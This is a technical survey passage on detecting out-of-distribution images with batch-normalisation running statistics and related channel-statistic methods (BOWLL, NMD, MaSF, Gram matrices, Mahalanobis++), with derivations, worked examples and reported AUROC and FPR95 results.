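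Pixel statistics can identify a handwritten digit as out-of-distribution because the image is mostly black, which puts its mean far below the stored means. They fail on random noise with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, because CIFAR-10's pixels have similar statistics. The average over 1,024 noisy pixels is typically within about 0.01 of 0.5, whereas real photographs range from dark to bright. IN-DMS therefore scored the noise as more typical of the training data than most photographs, with an AUROC of 8%.

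Scores from all the BN layers do detect this noise. Begon and Geurts explain that convolutions combine the colour channels, so later activations reflect how the channels vary together. In a photograph the three channels tend to rise and fall together from pixel to pixel, while in the noise they vary independently.

### The Gaussian score in BOWLL

Kamath, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *BOWLL*, describe a classifier that keeps learning from a stream of new data. To avoid training on corrupted or irrelevant images, it scores incoming batches of four or eight against the running statistics, though the formula also works for one image. The score models each activation as a normal variable with the stored mean and variance:

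$$\eta_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{(x_i - \mu_i)^2}{\sigma_i^2}$$

The sum runs over $d$ activations. $\eta_0$ is the negative log probability of the activations under this model, up to a constant and a factor of two. It sums the same squares as DMS-AOS but counts every activation equally, so layers with large activation maps have more weight. *Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection via Batch Normalization* (2023) includes a similar baseline, which applies batch normalisation to the 2,048 features before the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-152 and measures their distance from the origin. With the statistics from training, that distance is essentially the square root of $\eta_0$ for a single layer.

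Because $\eta_0$ is smallest when every activation equals its running mean, an input that barely activates the network looks perfectly familiar. Kamath and colleagues found that some data they wanted to discard produced unusually small activations, and they corrected the score:

$$\eta_1 = \eta_0 - d \ln \eta_0$$

Suppose $d = 4$, and three inputs give standardised values that all have size 1, 3 or 0.1.

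| Size of each standardised value | $\eta_0$ | $\eta_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 36 | 21.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 12.9 |

The input with values of 0.1 is the most familiar of the three according to $\eta_0$. Any threshold on $\eta_1$ between −1.5 and 12.9 accepts the input with values of 1 and flags the other two. The derivative of $\eta_1$ with respect to $\eta_0$ is $1 - d/\eta_0$, so $\eta_1$ is lowest at $\eta_0 = d$ and rises on both sides.

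That minimum is in the right place, because if the activations were independent normal variables, each term of $\eta_0$ would average 1 and the sum would average $d$. For $d = 4$, a sum of 0.04 or less would occur only about once in 5,000 inputs. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same effect with a Gaussian distribution centred on a uniformly grey image. That image has the highest probability density, but samples from the distribution almost never resemble it, because nearly all of them lie about $\sqrt{d}$ standard deviations from the centre.

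Their own remedy flags an input whose log probability is far from its average in either direction. For a Gaussian, this amounts to thresholding $\tfrac{1}{2}|\eta_0 - d|$. With few activations this works less well than $\eta_1$ on the low side, because the difference can never exceed $d/2$ there. The input with values of 0.1 gets 1.98, and about 9% of ordinary inputs would deviate at least that much. The logarithm in $\eta_1$ has no such ceiling. With many activations the two rules nearly agree on moderate departures, since close to the minimum

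$$\eta_1 \approx d - d\ln d + \frac{(\eta_0 - d)^2}{2d}$$

and the last term depends only on the size of $\eta_0 - d$.

### Deriving both scores from hypotheses about outliers

Kamath and colleagues derive $\eta_0$ and $\eta_1$ by comparing two explanations of the activations $x$. Under the inlier hypothesis, $x$ comes from the stored normal distribution, so $\ln p_{\text{in}}(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\eta_0 + \text{constant}$. Bayes' theorem then gives the log odds that $x$ is an outlier as

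$$\ln p_{\text{out}}(x) - \ln p_{\text{in}}(x) + \text{constant}$$

where the constant holds the prior odds. The result depends on what one assumes about outliers.

If outliers are equally likely to produce any activations, then $\ln p_{\text{out}}$ is constant and the log odds are $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta_0$ plus a constant. A uniform distribution is the limit of a normal distribution as its variance grows without bound, so this hypothesis amounts to certainty that outliers have enormous variance. It excludes outliers with unusually small activations, so $\eta_0$ does not detect them.

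The correction comes from assuming that the variance of outliers is unknown. Kamath and colleagues express this with a multivariate t-distribution, which describes a normal variable whose mean and covariance someone has estimated from $\nu$ earlier observations. Its density depends on $x$ through

$$\left(1 + \frac{\eta_0}{\nu}\right)^{-(\nu + d)/2}$$

As $\nu$ shrinks to 0, meaning no earlier observations at all, the 1 becomes negligible and the exponent approaches $-d/2$. What remains is proportional to $\eta_0^{-d/2}$, so $\ln p_{\text{out}} = -\tfrac{d}{2}\ln \eta_0$ plus a constant. The log odds are then

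$$\tfrac{1}{2}\eta_0 - \tfrac{d}{2}\ln\eta_0 + \text{constant}$$

Doubling this and dropping the constant gives $\eta_1$. More directly, if outliers follow the stored normal distribution scaled by an unknown factor $s$, and every order of magnitude of $s$ is equally plausible, averaging over $s$ also gives a density proportional to $\eta_0^{-d/2}$.

Neither outlier density is a true probability distribution, because its total over all possible activations is infinite. The constants are therefore arbitrary, and a score of 0 doesn't mean even odds. The derivation justifies the shape of $\eta_1$ but doesn't determine where an operator should put the threshold.

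The single sum also doesn't show where a departure occurs. With $d = 4$, the standardised values (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both give $\eta_0 = 4$ and the lowest possible $\eta_1$. If one layer responds too strongly to an image and another too weakly, the errors can cancel in the total. DMS and DSS avoid this cancellation by measuring each channel separately before averaging.

### Two kinds of variation in one stored variance

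All of these scores treat the running variance as the normal spread of activations for a single image. But it covers all positions of all images in a batch, as *Understanding Batch Normalization* (2018) sets out, so by the law of total variance it is the sum of two parts:

$$\sigma_c^2 = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\text{image means})}_{\text{between images}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\text{variance within an image}]}_{\text{within images}}$$

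After standardisation the two parts add up to 1, so the variance of $M_c$ across familiar images is less than 1. The average of $S_c^2$ is also less than 1, unless all the images have the same channel mean. For example, if a channel has a running variance of 4, of which 1 comes from differences between images, then across familiar images $M_c$ has a standard deviation of 0.5 and $S_c^2$ averages 0.75. DSS still measures departures from $S_c = 1$. In this channel, a foreign image with slightly stronger texture than usual could have $S_c = 1$ and add nothing to the score, while a typical familiar image, with $S_c$ around 0.87, adds a little.

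The share of variance due to image means differs between channels, which is a problem for DMS. If image means account for 4% of the variance in one channel and 64% in another, the standard deviations of $M_c$ are 0.2 and 0.8. A value of $M_c = 1$ is then five standard deviations out in the first channel and only 1.25 in the second, yet it adds the same amount to DMS in both. The channels whose means vary most among ordinary photographs therefore contribute most of the score. Detectors with access to training images can learn weights that correct for this.

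*Proxy-Normalizing Activations to Match Batch Normalization while Removing Batch Dependence* (2021) splits a channel's average squared activation into four terms: the squared overall mean (about 0 after standardisation), the variance of the image means, the square of the average within-image standard deviation, and the variance of the within-image standard deviation across images. On familiar data, the channel's average DMS should equal the variance of the image means. The running statistics record only the total of the four terms, so an operator without images can't recover any of them.

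Another option is to assume the split. *NOTE* (2022), a method for adapting a network to changing test data, compares each image's channel mean and variance with the stored ones to decide whether to correct the normalisation. It treats the $L$ positions of an activation map as independent draws from a normal distribution with the stored mean and variance. With $L = 64$, the channel mean should then have a standard deviation of 0.125 in standardised units, so a value of 0.5 would be four standard deviations from the stored mean. But 0.5 is ordinary in the example above, where a quarter of the variance lies between images, so assuming independence makes a test too strict. Using the full running variance instead makes it too lenient.

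Begon and Geurts encountered this distinction when preparing their images. The standard deviations commonly used to normalise CIFAR images include only the variation within images, so Begon and Geurts computed the total standard deviations themselves. For ImageNet, they kept the within-image figures because the existing networks had used them in training. They describe the difference as slight.

### Correlated channels and mixed classes

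Standardising each channel separately amounts to assuming that the features are independent, as *Batch Normalization and the impact of batch structure* (2018) notes. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this simplification, and the error can be large. Suppose two standardised channels have a correlation of 0.9 on familiar images. One input has the values 1.5 and 1.5, and another has 1.5 and −1.5. For both inputs $\eta_0 = 4.5$. If the score used the true covariance matrix, it would be 2.4 for the first input, which fits the correlation, and 45 for the second, which doesn't.

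A later layer can recover some of this information. If one of its filters subtracts one channel from the other, familiar images give differences with a standard deviation of 0.45, and the pattern-breaking input gives a difference of 3, or 6.7 standard deviations. This alone adds 45 to $\eta_0$. But the network has such a filter only if the filter helped to classify the training images.

Correlations between activations also make familiar images vary more in their total score than the Gaussian model predicts. A layer with 64 channels and 32 × 32 maps has 65,536 activations. If they were independent, $\eta_0$ would stay within about 1% of 65,536 for most familiar images. Real photographs can differ by much more, because a busy picture raises thousands of activations at once. An image with $\eta_0$ 20% above $d$ gets an $\eta_1$ about 1,160 above the minimum. Read as twice the log odds, that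 would be overwhelming evidence of an outlier. The number may still rank images sensibly, but an operator shouldn't read it as a probability.

Because all classes share one mean, DMS can be lower for foreign images than for familiar ones. If a channel's standardised mean is about −1 for frogs and +1 for trucks, a foreign image with a value of 0 adds nothing to DMS, while a typical frog or truck adds about 1. Averaging over many channels may make such cases less noticeable, but it doesn't remove the bias towards images whose activations fall between those of the classes.

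The running statistics may also be a poor reference for some networks. *DisCoPatch* (2025) reports that an OOD detector separated in-distribution and OOD images poorly when its BN layers used running statistics, and much better when they used statistics from the test images, even in batches of one. That network had come to depend on batch statistics during training, so the result may not carry over to ordinary classifiers. The comparison also varied only the statistics used for normalisation, and didn't test the deviations that DMS measures.

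### Inputs that fit the stored statistics

An OOD input can match every mean and variance. At the input layer, shuffling the pixels of a photograph leaves all the IN scores unchanged. Later layers should react to the shuffled image, because their filters respond to patterns of neighbouring pixels. Photographs of new classes are harder to detect, because a truck, for example, has the same kinds of edges, colours and textures as the cars the network was trained on. Begon and Geurts trained networks on five CIFAR-10 classes, used the other five as OOD data, and judged the BN scores inadequate for detecting them.

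It is also possible to construct inputs that fit. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, introduced DeepInversion, a form of model inversion, which means producing images from a trained network. It starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to reduce three quantities. One is the classification loss for a chosen class, and another penalises jagged or extreme pixels. The third measures the distance from the running statistics:

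$$R_{\text{feature}} = \sum_l \lVert \mu_l(\hat{x}) - \mu_l^{\text{run}} \rVert_2 + \sum_l \lVert \sigma_l^2(\hat{x}) - \sigma_l^{2,\text{run}} \rVert_2$$

Here $\mu_l(\hat{x})$ and $\sigma_l^2(\hat{x})$ are the channel means and variances in layer $l$ over a whole batch of synthetic images. For CIFAR-10, each batch held 256 images and was adjusted 2,000 times.

To test how much information the synthetic images preserved, Yin and colleagues used them to train a new ResNet-18 to copy the predictions of a ResNet-34 with 95.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With images generated from the classification loss alone, the ResNet-18 reached 13.6% accuracy on real photographs. Adding the pixel penalty raised this to 30.0%, and then adding the BN term raised it to 91.4%. The running statistics therefore hold a lot of information about the training images as a group.

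This is encouraging for detection, but it also shows that an optimiser can search directly for inputs that fit the stored statistics. Kamath and colleagues, who use DeepInversion to help their classifier retain old classes, say the pixel penalties are meant to prevent arbitrary or noisy inputs that merely satisfy the BN statistics. An attacker who wanted such an input would leave the penalties out. DeepInversion matches the statistics over a batch, so a single image can still depart from them, but someone could run the same optimisation on one image. Real photographs don't match every running mean, so an image that did would get a lower DMS than any of them.

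### Class-conditional impressions

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples via Class-Conditional Impressions Reappearing* (Chen, Qu and colleagues, 2023) uses model inversion to replace the single mean for all classes with a mean for each class, still without real training images. The method generates 2,500 synthetic images, or impressions, per CIFAR-10 class and records their average activations in each layer. For a new image, it takes a weighted average of the image's channel means in each layer, compares it with the same average for the predicted class's impressions, and adds up the weighted differences over the layers. The weights come from gradients that the method records while creating the impressions.

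Chen and colleagues plotted the mean activations of 1,000 real bird photographs beside those of the bird impressions and the BN running means. The impressions' means were closer to those of the real birds than the running means were. Some of that advantage is expected because the running means also cover nine other classes. In detection, the class means outperformed the running means under all four layer weightings the researchers tried.

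With a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, the method's AUROC averaged 97.5% over seven OOD datasets, against 94.8% for energy and 93.7% for maximum softmax probability. It reached 98.8% on house numbers and 91.1% on CIFAR-100. These two results are more informative than the average, because at least two of the seven datasets consist of resized images, which can contain artefacts that make them easier to detect.

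The impressions do not fully replace training images. Chen and colleagues also gave them to three detectors that normally learn from real training data. The best detector, which compares correlations between channels, averaged 87.1% on three OOD datasets, compared with 98.9% for their own method. A weakness of their score is that it averages the channels before taking the difference, so a rise in one channel can offset a fall in another.

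### Setting a threshold

BOWLL sets its threshold with a bootstrap, which resamples stored data to estimate how much a quantity varies. It repeatedly draws random sets from a memory of 5,000 images, computes $\eta_1$ for each set, and uses a high quantile of these scores as the threshold. With 1,000 draws and the 99% quantile, for example, the threshold would be near the tenth-highest score. Each set must be the same size as the batches the detector will test, because scores vary less when they are computed from more images.

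The procedure comes from Nalisnick and colleagues, who drew from held-out validation images because a model can fit its training images unusually well. BOWLL draws from images that the classifier trains on, which could make the threshold too strict for new images of familiar classes. The threshold could also be too lenient, because when the memory fills with new data, BOWLL favours images with widely spread activations, and those tend to have a high $\eta_0$. In either case, the quantile controls how many familiar batches the detector rejects, but not how many foreign ones it misses.

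The bootstrap doesn't rely on the Gaussian model, but it needs stored images. Begon and Geurts deliberately worked without any and concluded that they could not set a reliable threshold for difficult OOD data. For a DenseNet-121 trained on CIFAR-10, they report the range containing the middle half of each dataset's scores.

| Score | CIFAR-10 test images | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| DMS | 9.4 to 11.5 | 8.7 to 10.8 |
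| DSS | 7.7 to 8.7 | 7.9 to 9.1 |

The score ranges for in-distribution and out-of-distribution images overlap almost entirely, and the out-of-distribution images score lower on DMS. The scale of DMS also differs between the published results. In the plots for a ResNet-50, it stays at or below roughly 1.2. Part of that gap may come from a different normalisation in the table, since an average squared departure of 10 would be strange for in-distribution images. Images generated by model inversion probably wouldn't give a reliable threshold either, because the optimiser fits them to the running statistics, and a threshold based on their scores could reject many real photographs.

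Begon and Geurts suggest setting the threshold with a few inputs collected after deployment. If a person can label some as familiar or foreign, a handful may be enough, because the threshold is a single number. Without labels, the operator has to assume something about the foreign inputs. An operator who expects 5% of inputs to be foreign can flag the 5% with the highest scores, provided foreign inputs score higher. If the foreign inputs come from one stable source and score far from the familiar ones, an algorithm can split the scores into two groups that each vary as little as possible.

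## Detectors trained or calibrated on channel statistics

DMS weights every channel equally. An operator who has example images can do better by training a small classifier that weights the channels, or by recording the normal range of each channel and judging new images against it.

### Learning a weight for each channel

In a hypothetical example, the means of two independent channels have standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.8 across familiar images. Images of house numbers raise the first mean by 0.6 and the second by 0.8. If each channel's mean is normally distributed with the same spread in both datasets, adding the two means with equal weights gives an AUROC of 88.5%. The best weights, found by dividing each shift by the channel's variance, give the first channel twelve times the weight of the second and raise the AUROC to 98.7%.

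These weights work only for the kind of shift they were fitted to. If another out-of-distribution dataset lowered both means, the same weighted sum would rank its images as strongly in-distribution. DMS squares each deviation, so it detects shifts in either direction.

Quintanilha and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples Using Low-Order Deep Features Statistics*, trained a logistic regression on the means and standard deviations of a network's channels. A logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability:

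$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-b - \sum_c (w_c m_c + v_c s_c)\right)}$$

Here $m_c$ and $s_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of channel $c$ for the image, and training chooses the weights $w_c$ and $v_c$ and the constant $b$. According to Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, this method did about as well as the leading detector of the time, which used Mahalanobis distances. Unlike that detector and ODIN, it doesn't rely on small pixel changes, so it can work on inputs without pixels, such as text.

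The logistic regression needs foreign images in its training data. Sastry and Oore object that detectors of this type don't transfer between foreign datasets or between networks, so an operator would have to train a new one for each combination of dataset and network.

### Neural Mean Discrepancy

Dong and colleagues built a similar detector on channel means alone. For each channel, they subtract the BN layer's running mean from the image's average activation:

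$$\text{NMD}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_{c,i} - \mu_c^{\text{run}}$$

where $x_{c,i}$ is the activation of channel $c$ at position $i$. The differences for all channels in all layers form one long vector, the Neural Mean Discrepancy (NMD). The average size of its entries can serve as a score for small batches without any training. For single images, Dong and colleagues feed the vector to a logistic regression or to a neural network with three layers.

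They derive the idea from *integral probability metrics*, which measure the distance between two distributions by comparing averages:

$$\text{IPM}_{\mathcal{F}}(Q, P) = \sup_{\varphi \in \mathcal{F}} \left(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\varphi(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[\varphi(s)]\right)$$

$P$ is the training distribution and $Q$ is the distribution of the new inputs. The metric is the largest difference between the averages of $\varphi$ under $P$ and $Q$, over all functions $\varphi$ in the family $\mathcal{F}$. Finding the function that gives this largest difference, called the *witness function*, usually takes a lot of computation. NMD skips the search and uses each channel of the trained classifier as a witness function. If $\mathcal{F}$ contained only these channels and their negatives, the metric would equal the largest absolute entry of the NMD vector.

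A single image is normally far too small a sample for comparing averages. Dong and colleagues argue that averaging over positions helps, because each position responds to a different patch of the image. But the gain is limited because neighbouring positions resemble each other.

The running means turn out to be unnecessary once a logistic regression uses the vector, because

$$b + \sum_c w_c\,(m_c - \mu_c^{\text{run}}) = \Big(b - \sum_c w_c\,\mu_c^{\text{run}}\Big) + \sum_c w_c\, m_c$$

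Subtracting the running means changes only the constant term in a logistic regression, which training adjusts anyway. The logistic version of NMD is therefore the detector of Quintanilha and colleagues without the standard deviations, and it would work equally well without subtracting the running means. The subtraction does matter for an untrained score, such as the average size of the entries.

### What the NMD detector learned from

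The detector's performance depends on its training images. The AUROCs below are for a ResNet-34 classifier trained on CIFAR-10. In the second column, the detector's out-of-distribution training images came from CIFAR-100. In the third, Dong and colleagues instead used CIFAR-10 images cut into 16 shuffled blocks. The energy score needs no detector training.

| OOD test images | NMD, trained with CIFAR-100 | NMD, trained with shuffled CIFAR-10 | Energy |
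|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 95.4% | 90.1% | 87.1% |
| SVHN | 99.2% | 99.6% | 90.6% |
| Textures | 98.5% | 98.9% | 85.5% |
| Cropped LSUN | 99.2% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| Cropped ImageNet | 98.7% | 99.2% | 93.6% |

The 95.4% on CIFAR-100 comes from a detector that had already seen training images of the same hundred classes. That makes the task closer to ordinary classification than to recognising something new. With shuffled images instead, NMD's lead over energy on CIFAR-100 shrinks from about eight points to three. On the other four datasets, real foreign images gave no consistent advantage over shuffled ones. (Dong and colleagues abbreviate cropped ImageNet as "ImageNet-C", which elsewhere means corrupted ImageNet.)

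They also replaced the means with standard deviations, again training with CIFAR-100. The AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 95.3%, and using both kinds of statistic gave 95.6%. Means and standard deviations evidently carry much the same information for this pair of datasets, at least for a detector trained on examples from both datasets.

In the second column, a detector trained on CIFAR-100 transferred well to four datasets not used in its training, which also answers part of Sastry and Oore's objection. But those four are easier to detect than CIFAR-100. Transfer from an easy dataset to a difficult one is a harder test, and the layer study suggests that such transfer might fail.

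In that study, a logistic regression using only the first five layers achieved the best AUROC on SVHN. Its largest weights were on early layers, which respond to simple features such as edges and colours. For CIFAR-100, AUROC kept rising as the regression used more layers, and deep layers received more weight. A detector trained on SVHN's house numbers would probably give little weight to the deep layers needed for CIFAR-100.

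Dong and colleagues also trained detectors on only 25 familiar and 25 foreign images, and NMD still did better than ODIN, Mahalanobis distance, Gram matrices and energy. Logistic regression was a safer choice than the small neural network, which overfitted slightly. But even the logistic regression has about 8,000 weights here, enough to separate almost any 50 images perfectly, so its success must depend partly on the usual penalty against large weights, which makes training spread the weight over many channels.

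The detector raises the time per image only from 6.7 to 7.5 milliseconds, compared with 25.7 for the Mahalanobis detector and 370 for Gram matrices.

### MaSF and its p-values

Building a record of normal behaviour requires only familiar images, without the foreign images or substitutes needed to set weights. *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) expresses each departure from normal as a *p-value*, the probability that a familiar image would give a value at least as extreme. DSS-EXT assumed a chi-squared distribution, but Haroush and colleagues measure the actual distributions.

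The MaSF test, named for max, Simes and Fisher, reduces each channel to its maximum over all positions. It then checks where that maximum falls among the channel's maxima for training images of the predicted class. A maximum in either tail gives a small p-value.

The next step combines the p-values of the $m$ channels in a layer by Simes's rule. This sorts them from smallest to largest and computes

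$$T_{\text{Simes}} = \min_i \frac{m}{i}\, q_{(i)}$$

where $q_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest. Comparison with the training images turns this number into one p-value per layer. Fisher's rule then combines the layers:

$$T_{\text{Fisher}} = -2 \sum_l \ln q_l$$

Simes's rule suits a strong signal in a few places, while Fisher's rule suits a weak signal in many. For example, one pair of p-values might be 0.04 and 0.5, and another 0.1 and 0.1. Simes's rule gives 0.08 for the first pair and 0.1 for the second. Smaller values are more suspicious under this rule, so the first pair ranks higher. Fisher's rule gives 7.8 and 9.2, and because larger values are more suspicious here, the second pair ranks higher.

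Textbook formulas for converting Fisher's sum into a p-value assume that the layers are independent, which they are not. MaSF therefore compares the new image's Fisher sum with those of validation images that were not used to train the network. If $n$ validation images belong to the class and $r$ of them have a Fisher sum at least as large as the new image's, the final p-value is $(r+1)/(n+1)$. With 800 validation images in the class, the p-value can't fall below about 0.00125.

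### The false-alarm guarantee

If a new image comes from the class being tested, its Fisher sum is one of $n + 1$ draws from the same distribution and is equally likely to take any place in their ranking. The chance that its p-value is at most 0.05 is therefore at most 5%. This holds for any distribution, even if the earlier p-values were poor, because the last comparison corrects for them.

The operator doesn't know the true class, though, so Haroush and colleagues compute the final p-value for every class and flag the image only if the largest is at most $\alpha$. The largest is at least as large as the true class's p-value, so the test flags at most a share $\alpha$ of familiar images.

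MaSF itself uses only the predicted class, which weakens the guarantee. The false-alarm rate is then at most

$$\alpha\, P(\text{correct prediction}) + P(\text{wrong prediction})$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, the limit is 9.75% for a classifier with 95% accuracy and 28.75% for one with 75% accuracy. These are worst cases, in which the test flags every misclassified image, though some operators would want it to do so.

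Both guarantees require validation images that are independent of the network's training set and come from the same distribution as the familiar test images. They hold on average over possible validation sets, so a particular set could produce somewhat more false alarms than the guaranteed rate. They don't cover noisy photographs of cats, because clean validation images don't show how often the test will flag noisy ones. They also don't limit how many foreign images the test misses.

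The main published comparison doesn't meet the first requirement. To match earlier work, Haroush and colleagues estimated all the distributions from the network's training images, then set the threshold so that 5% of familiar test images exceeded it. In a separate experiment, they used 800 held-out images per class for the final step and 200 more to check the result. The p-values for familiar images were then spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be, and detection rates barely changed.

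### What worked in MaSF

The main comparison covers 18 combinations of a network, a training dataset and an out-of-distribution (OOD) dataset. At a 5% false-alarm rate, MaSF detected 96.4% of OOD images on average, against 94.9% for Gram matrices and 46.7% for maximum softmax probability. Twelve of the combinations use resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, which are prone to artefacts. On the other six, MaSF averaged 92.6% and Gram matrices 88.3%. No combination pairs CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, so the comparison provides little evidence about near-OOD images.

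Replacing each channel's maximum with its mean lowered the detection rate from 96.4% to 91.1%. This is a disadvantage for detectors that rely on running statistics, because BN layers don't store maxima. Combining layers mattered far more, since the best version that used a single layer near the output detected only 64.7%.

Simes's rule worked better than Fisher's within a layer, and Haroush and colleagues suggest this may be because few channels react to out-of-distribution images or because the channels are strongly correlated. Another of their experiments favours correlation, since the average fell only to 95.2% when they kept a random tenth of the channels. If only a few channels had reacted, discarding nine in ten would probably have lost most of the signal.

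*DNN Layers Features Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), one of the approach's successors, cites MaSF's gains and also uses features from all layers of an already trained network.

### Gram matrices

MaSF considers each channel separately before combining the results, so it doesn't check which channels respond together. Sastry and Oore check this directly with *Gram matrices*. For channels $i$ and $j$ in the same layer, they multiply the activations at each position $k$ and add up the products:

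$$G_{ij} = \sum_k a_{i,k}\, a_{j,k}$$

For example, if channels A and B both have activations 1, 2, 0 and 0 across a map's four positions, the sum of their products at each position is 5. If B's activations are instead 0, 0, 1 and 2, the sum is 0. B's mean, standard deviation and maximum are the same in both cases, so a detector based only on those statistics cannot distinguish them.

Sastry and Oore also raise the activations to a power $p$ of up to 10 before multiplying, then take the $p$-th root of the sum. As $p$ grows, the result for positive activations approaches the largest product at any single position. High powers worked better than low ones for detecting out-of-distribution images, which agrees with MaSF's finding that maxima are more useful than means.

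The method needs no out-of-distribution images. For each class, it records the smallest and largest value of every entry among the training images that the network assigns to that class. For a new image, an entry within the range of the predicted class has a deviation of zero, and an entry outside it has a deviation equal to its relative distance from the nearer limit. The method adds up the deviations in each layer, divides each layer's total by its average on validation images, and sums the results to get the score.

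A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries for each power. Sastry and Oore store limits only for the sum of each row, which changed the results by less than half a percentage point. Even so, with ten powers, ten classes and two limits for each of ResNet-18's 4,800 channels, the method stores 960,000 numbers, compared with 9,600 in the network's BN layers.

With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Sastry and Oore's Gram-matrix method reached an AUROC of 99.5% on house numbers, but they acknowledge that it does poorly on near-OOD images. In Dong and colleagues' comparison, it scored 79.0% on CIFAR-100, below the 87.1% for energy. This may be because Gram matrices, a standard tool for describing an image's texture and style, are similar for the two datasets, which differ mainly in their objects.

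### Mahalanobis distance

Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a detector that stores both class averages and correlations. It computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes. The score for a new feature vector $u$ is its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

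$$\min_c\; (u - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (u - \mu_c)$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to deviations that are rare among familiar images, including those that break a correlation between features. A feature vector halfway between the frog and truck class means is far from both, although it may match the BN running means exactly. For ImageNet with 1,024 features, storing the class means takes about a million numbers, and the covariance matrix takes another 525,000.

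This covariance measures which features vary together across images, whereas a Gram matrix measures which channels respond at the same places within one image.

The original detector computed a distance in each of several layers and combined the distances using logistic regression, trained on either some of the out-of-distribution images or images altered to mislead the network. Most later versions use only the features just before the logits. They need no out-of-distribution images, but they lose the information from earlier layers.

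### Mahalanobis++ and the length of the feature vector

The single-layer version works very well for some networks and badly for others of similar accuracy. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, trace this to the length of the feature vector. The distance treats each class as a normal distribution with covariance $\Sigma$. In a space with many dimensions, vectors from such a distribution nearly all have about the same length, with

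$$\lVert u \rVert^2 \approx \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma) + \lVert \mu_c \rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the sum of the variances. In a SwinV2 network, a kind of vision transformer, lengths varied much more than this, both within classes and between them. Long vectors received high scores and short ones low scores, whether the image was familiar or foreign.

This can mislead the detector. Suppose $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix and a class mean has length 3. A familiar image that points in the same direction as the mean but has length 6.5 is at squared distance 12.25. A foreign image that points at a right angle to the mean and has length 1 is at squared distance 10, so it looks more familiar because it is short. The Gaussian score $\eta_0$ has a similar flaw.

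Müller and Hein divide every feature vector by its length before they compute the class means, the covariance matrix and the distance. In the example, the familiar image then lies on the class mean and the foreign one has a squared distance of 2. Dividing by length also made the spreads of the classes more similar, so one shared covariance matrix fits them better.

They tested 44 ImageNet networks on five OOD datasets. The figures below are FPR95 averaged over those datasets, so lower is better.

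| Network | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 41.6% | 26.7% | 35.5% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 25.0% | 21.0% | 27.2% |
| ViT-B16, "augreg" training | 25.7% | 28.3% | 33.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.5% | 52.0% | 95.9% |
| Average of all 44 | 42.5% | 34.9% | 53.0% |

Normalisation helped 41 of the 44 networks. Two of the three exceptions are transformers trained with the "augreg" recipe, whose vector lengths already behaved roughly as the Gaussian model predicts. The third is a ResNet-50 with BN layers. Normalisation also fixed failures on simple synthetic images such as plain black ones, which produce short feature vectors. A method fails one of these tests if it accepts at least 10% of the images. With SwinV2-B, the original distance failed 10 of 17 tests and Mahalanobis++ failed none.

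On CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis++ lowered the average FPR95 of eight networks from 52.5% to 44.1%. For two of these networks, the choice of network mattered more than the correction. With the correction, a ResNet-18 still accepted 72.9% of out-of-distribution images, while a small vision transformer pre-trained on a larger ImageNet collection accepted 18.6%.

### The average feature as a signal

The length that Mahalanobis++ discards can itself be useful. Guan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Discrepancy in Feature Statistic for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, noticed that the features before the logits tend to be larger for familiar images. They average all $d$ features and use the result to scale the negative energy:

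$$D(x) = \Big(1 + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} u_i\Big) \ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

A low $D$ marks an image as OOD. The method stores no class means, covariances or learned weights. It doesn't use running means either, because it tests only for low overall activation, not for unusual activation.

For an ImageNet ResNet-50, the average feature alone gave an AUROC of 87.1% over four out-of-distribution datasets, compared with 86.2% for the energy score. Guan and colleagues then added the average feature to a version of the energy score that clips large activations. This raised AUROC from 93.0% to 95.7% and cut FPR95 from 31.4% to 19.2%.

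The gain was less consistent on CIFAR-10. With a ResNet-18, AUROC rose by one point but FPR95 got slightly worse. Guan and colleagues suggest that a network can separate ten classes by the direction of their feature vectors alone, so it is less necessary for training to make familiar vectors long. On CIFAR-100, where more classes share the feature space, the average feature cut the FPR95 of a wide ResNet from 67.8% to 49.3%.

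Müller and Hein point out that out-of-distribution images do not have shorter feature vectors in every network, but their results don't rule out length as a useful signal. In SwinV2-B, many out-of-distribution images did have short vectors. This made them look more familiar under the original Mahalanobis distance, but under the score of Guan and colleagues it would be evidence that they were out-of-distribution.

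### The spread and peak of each map

All of these final-layer detectors start from each channel's average over positions, which doesn't show how the activations were spread across the map. For example, a 7 × 7 map with one activation of 4.9 and 48 zeros has a mean of 0.1, the same as a map with 0.1 everywhere. But their maxima differ (4.9 and 0.1), as do their standard deviations (about 0.7 and 0).

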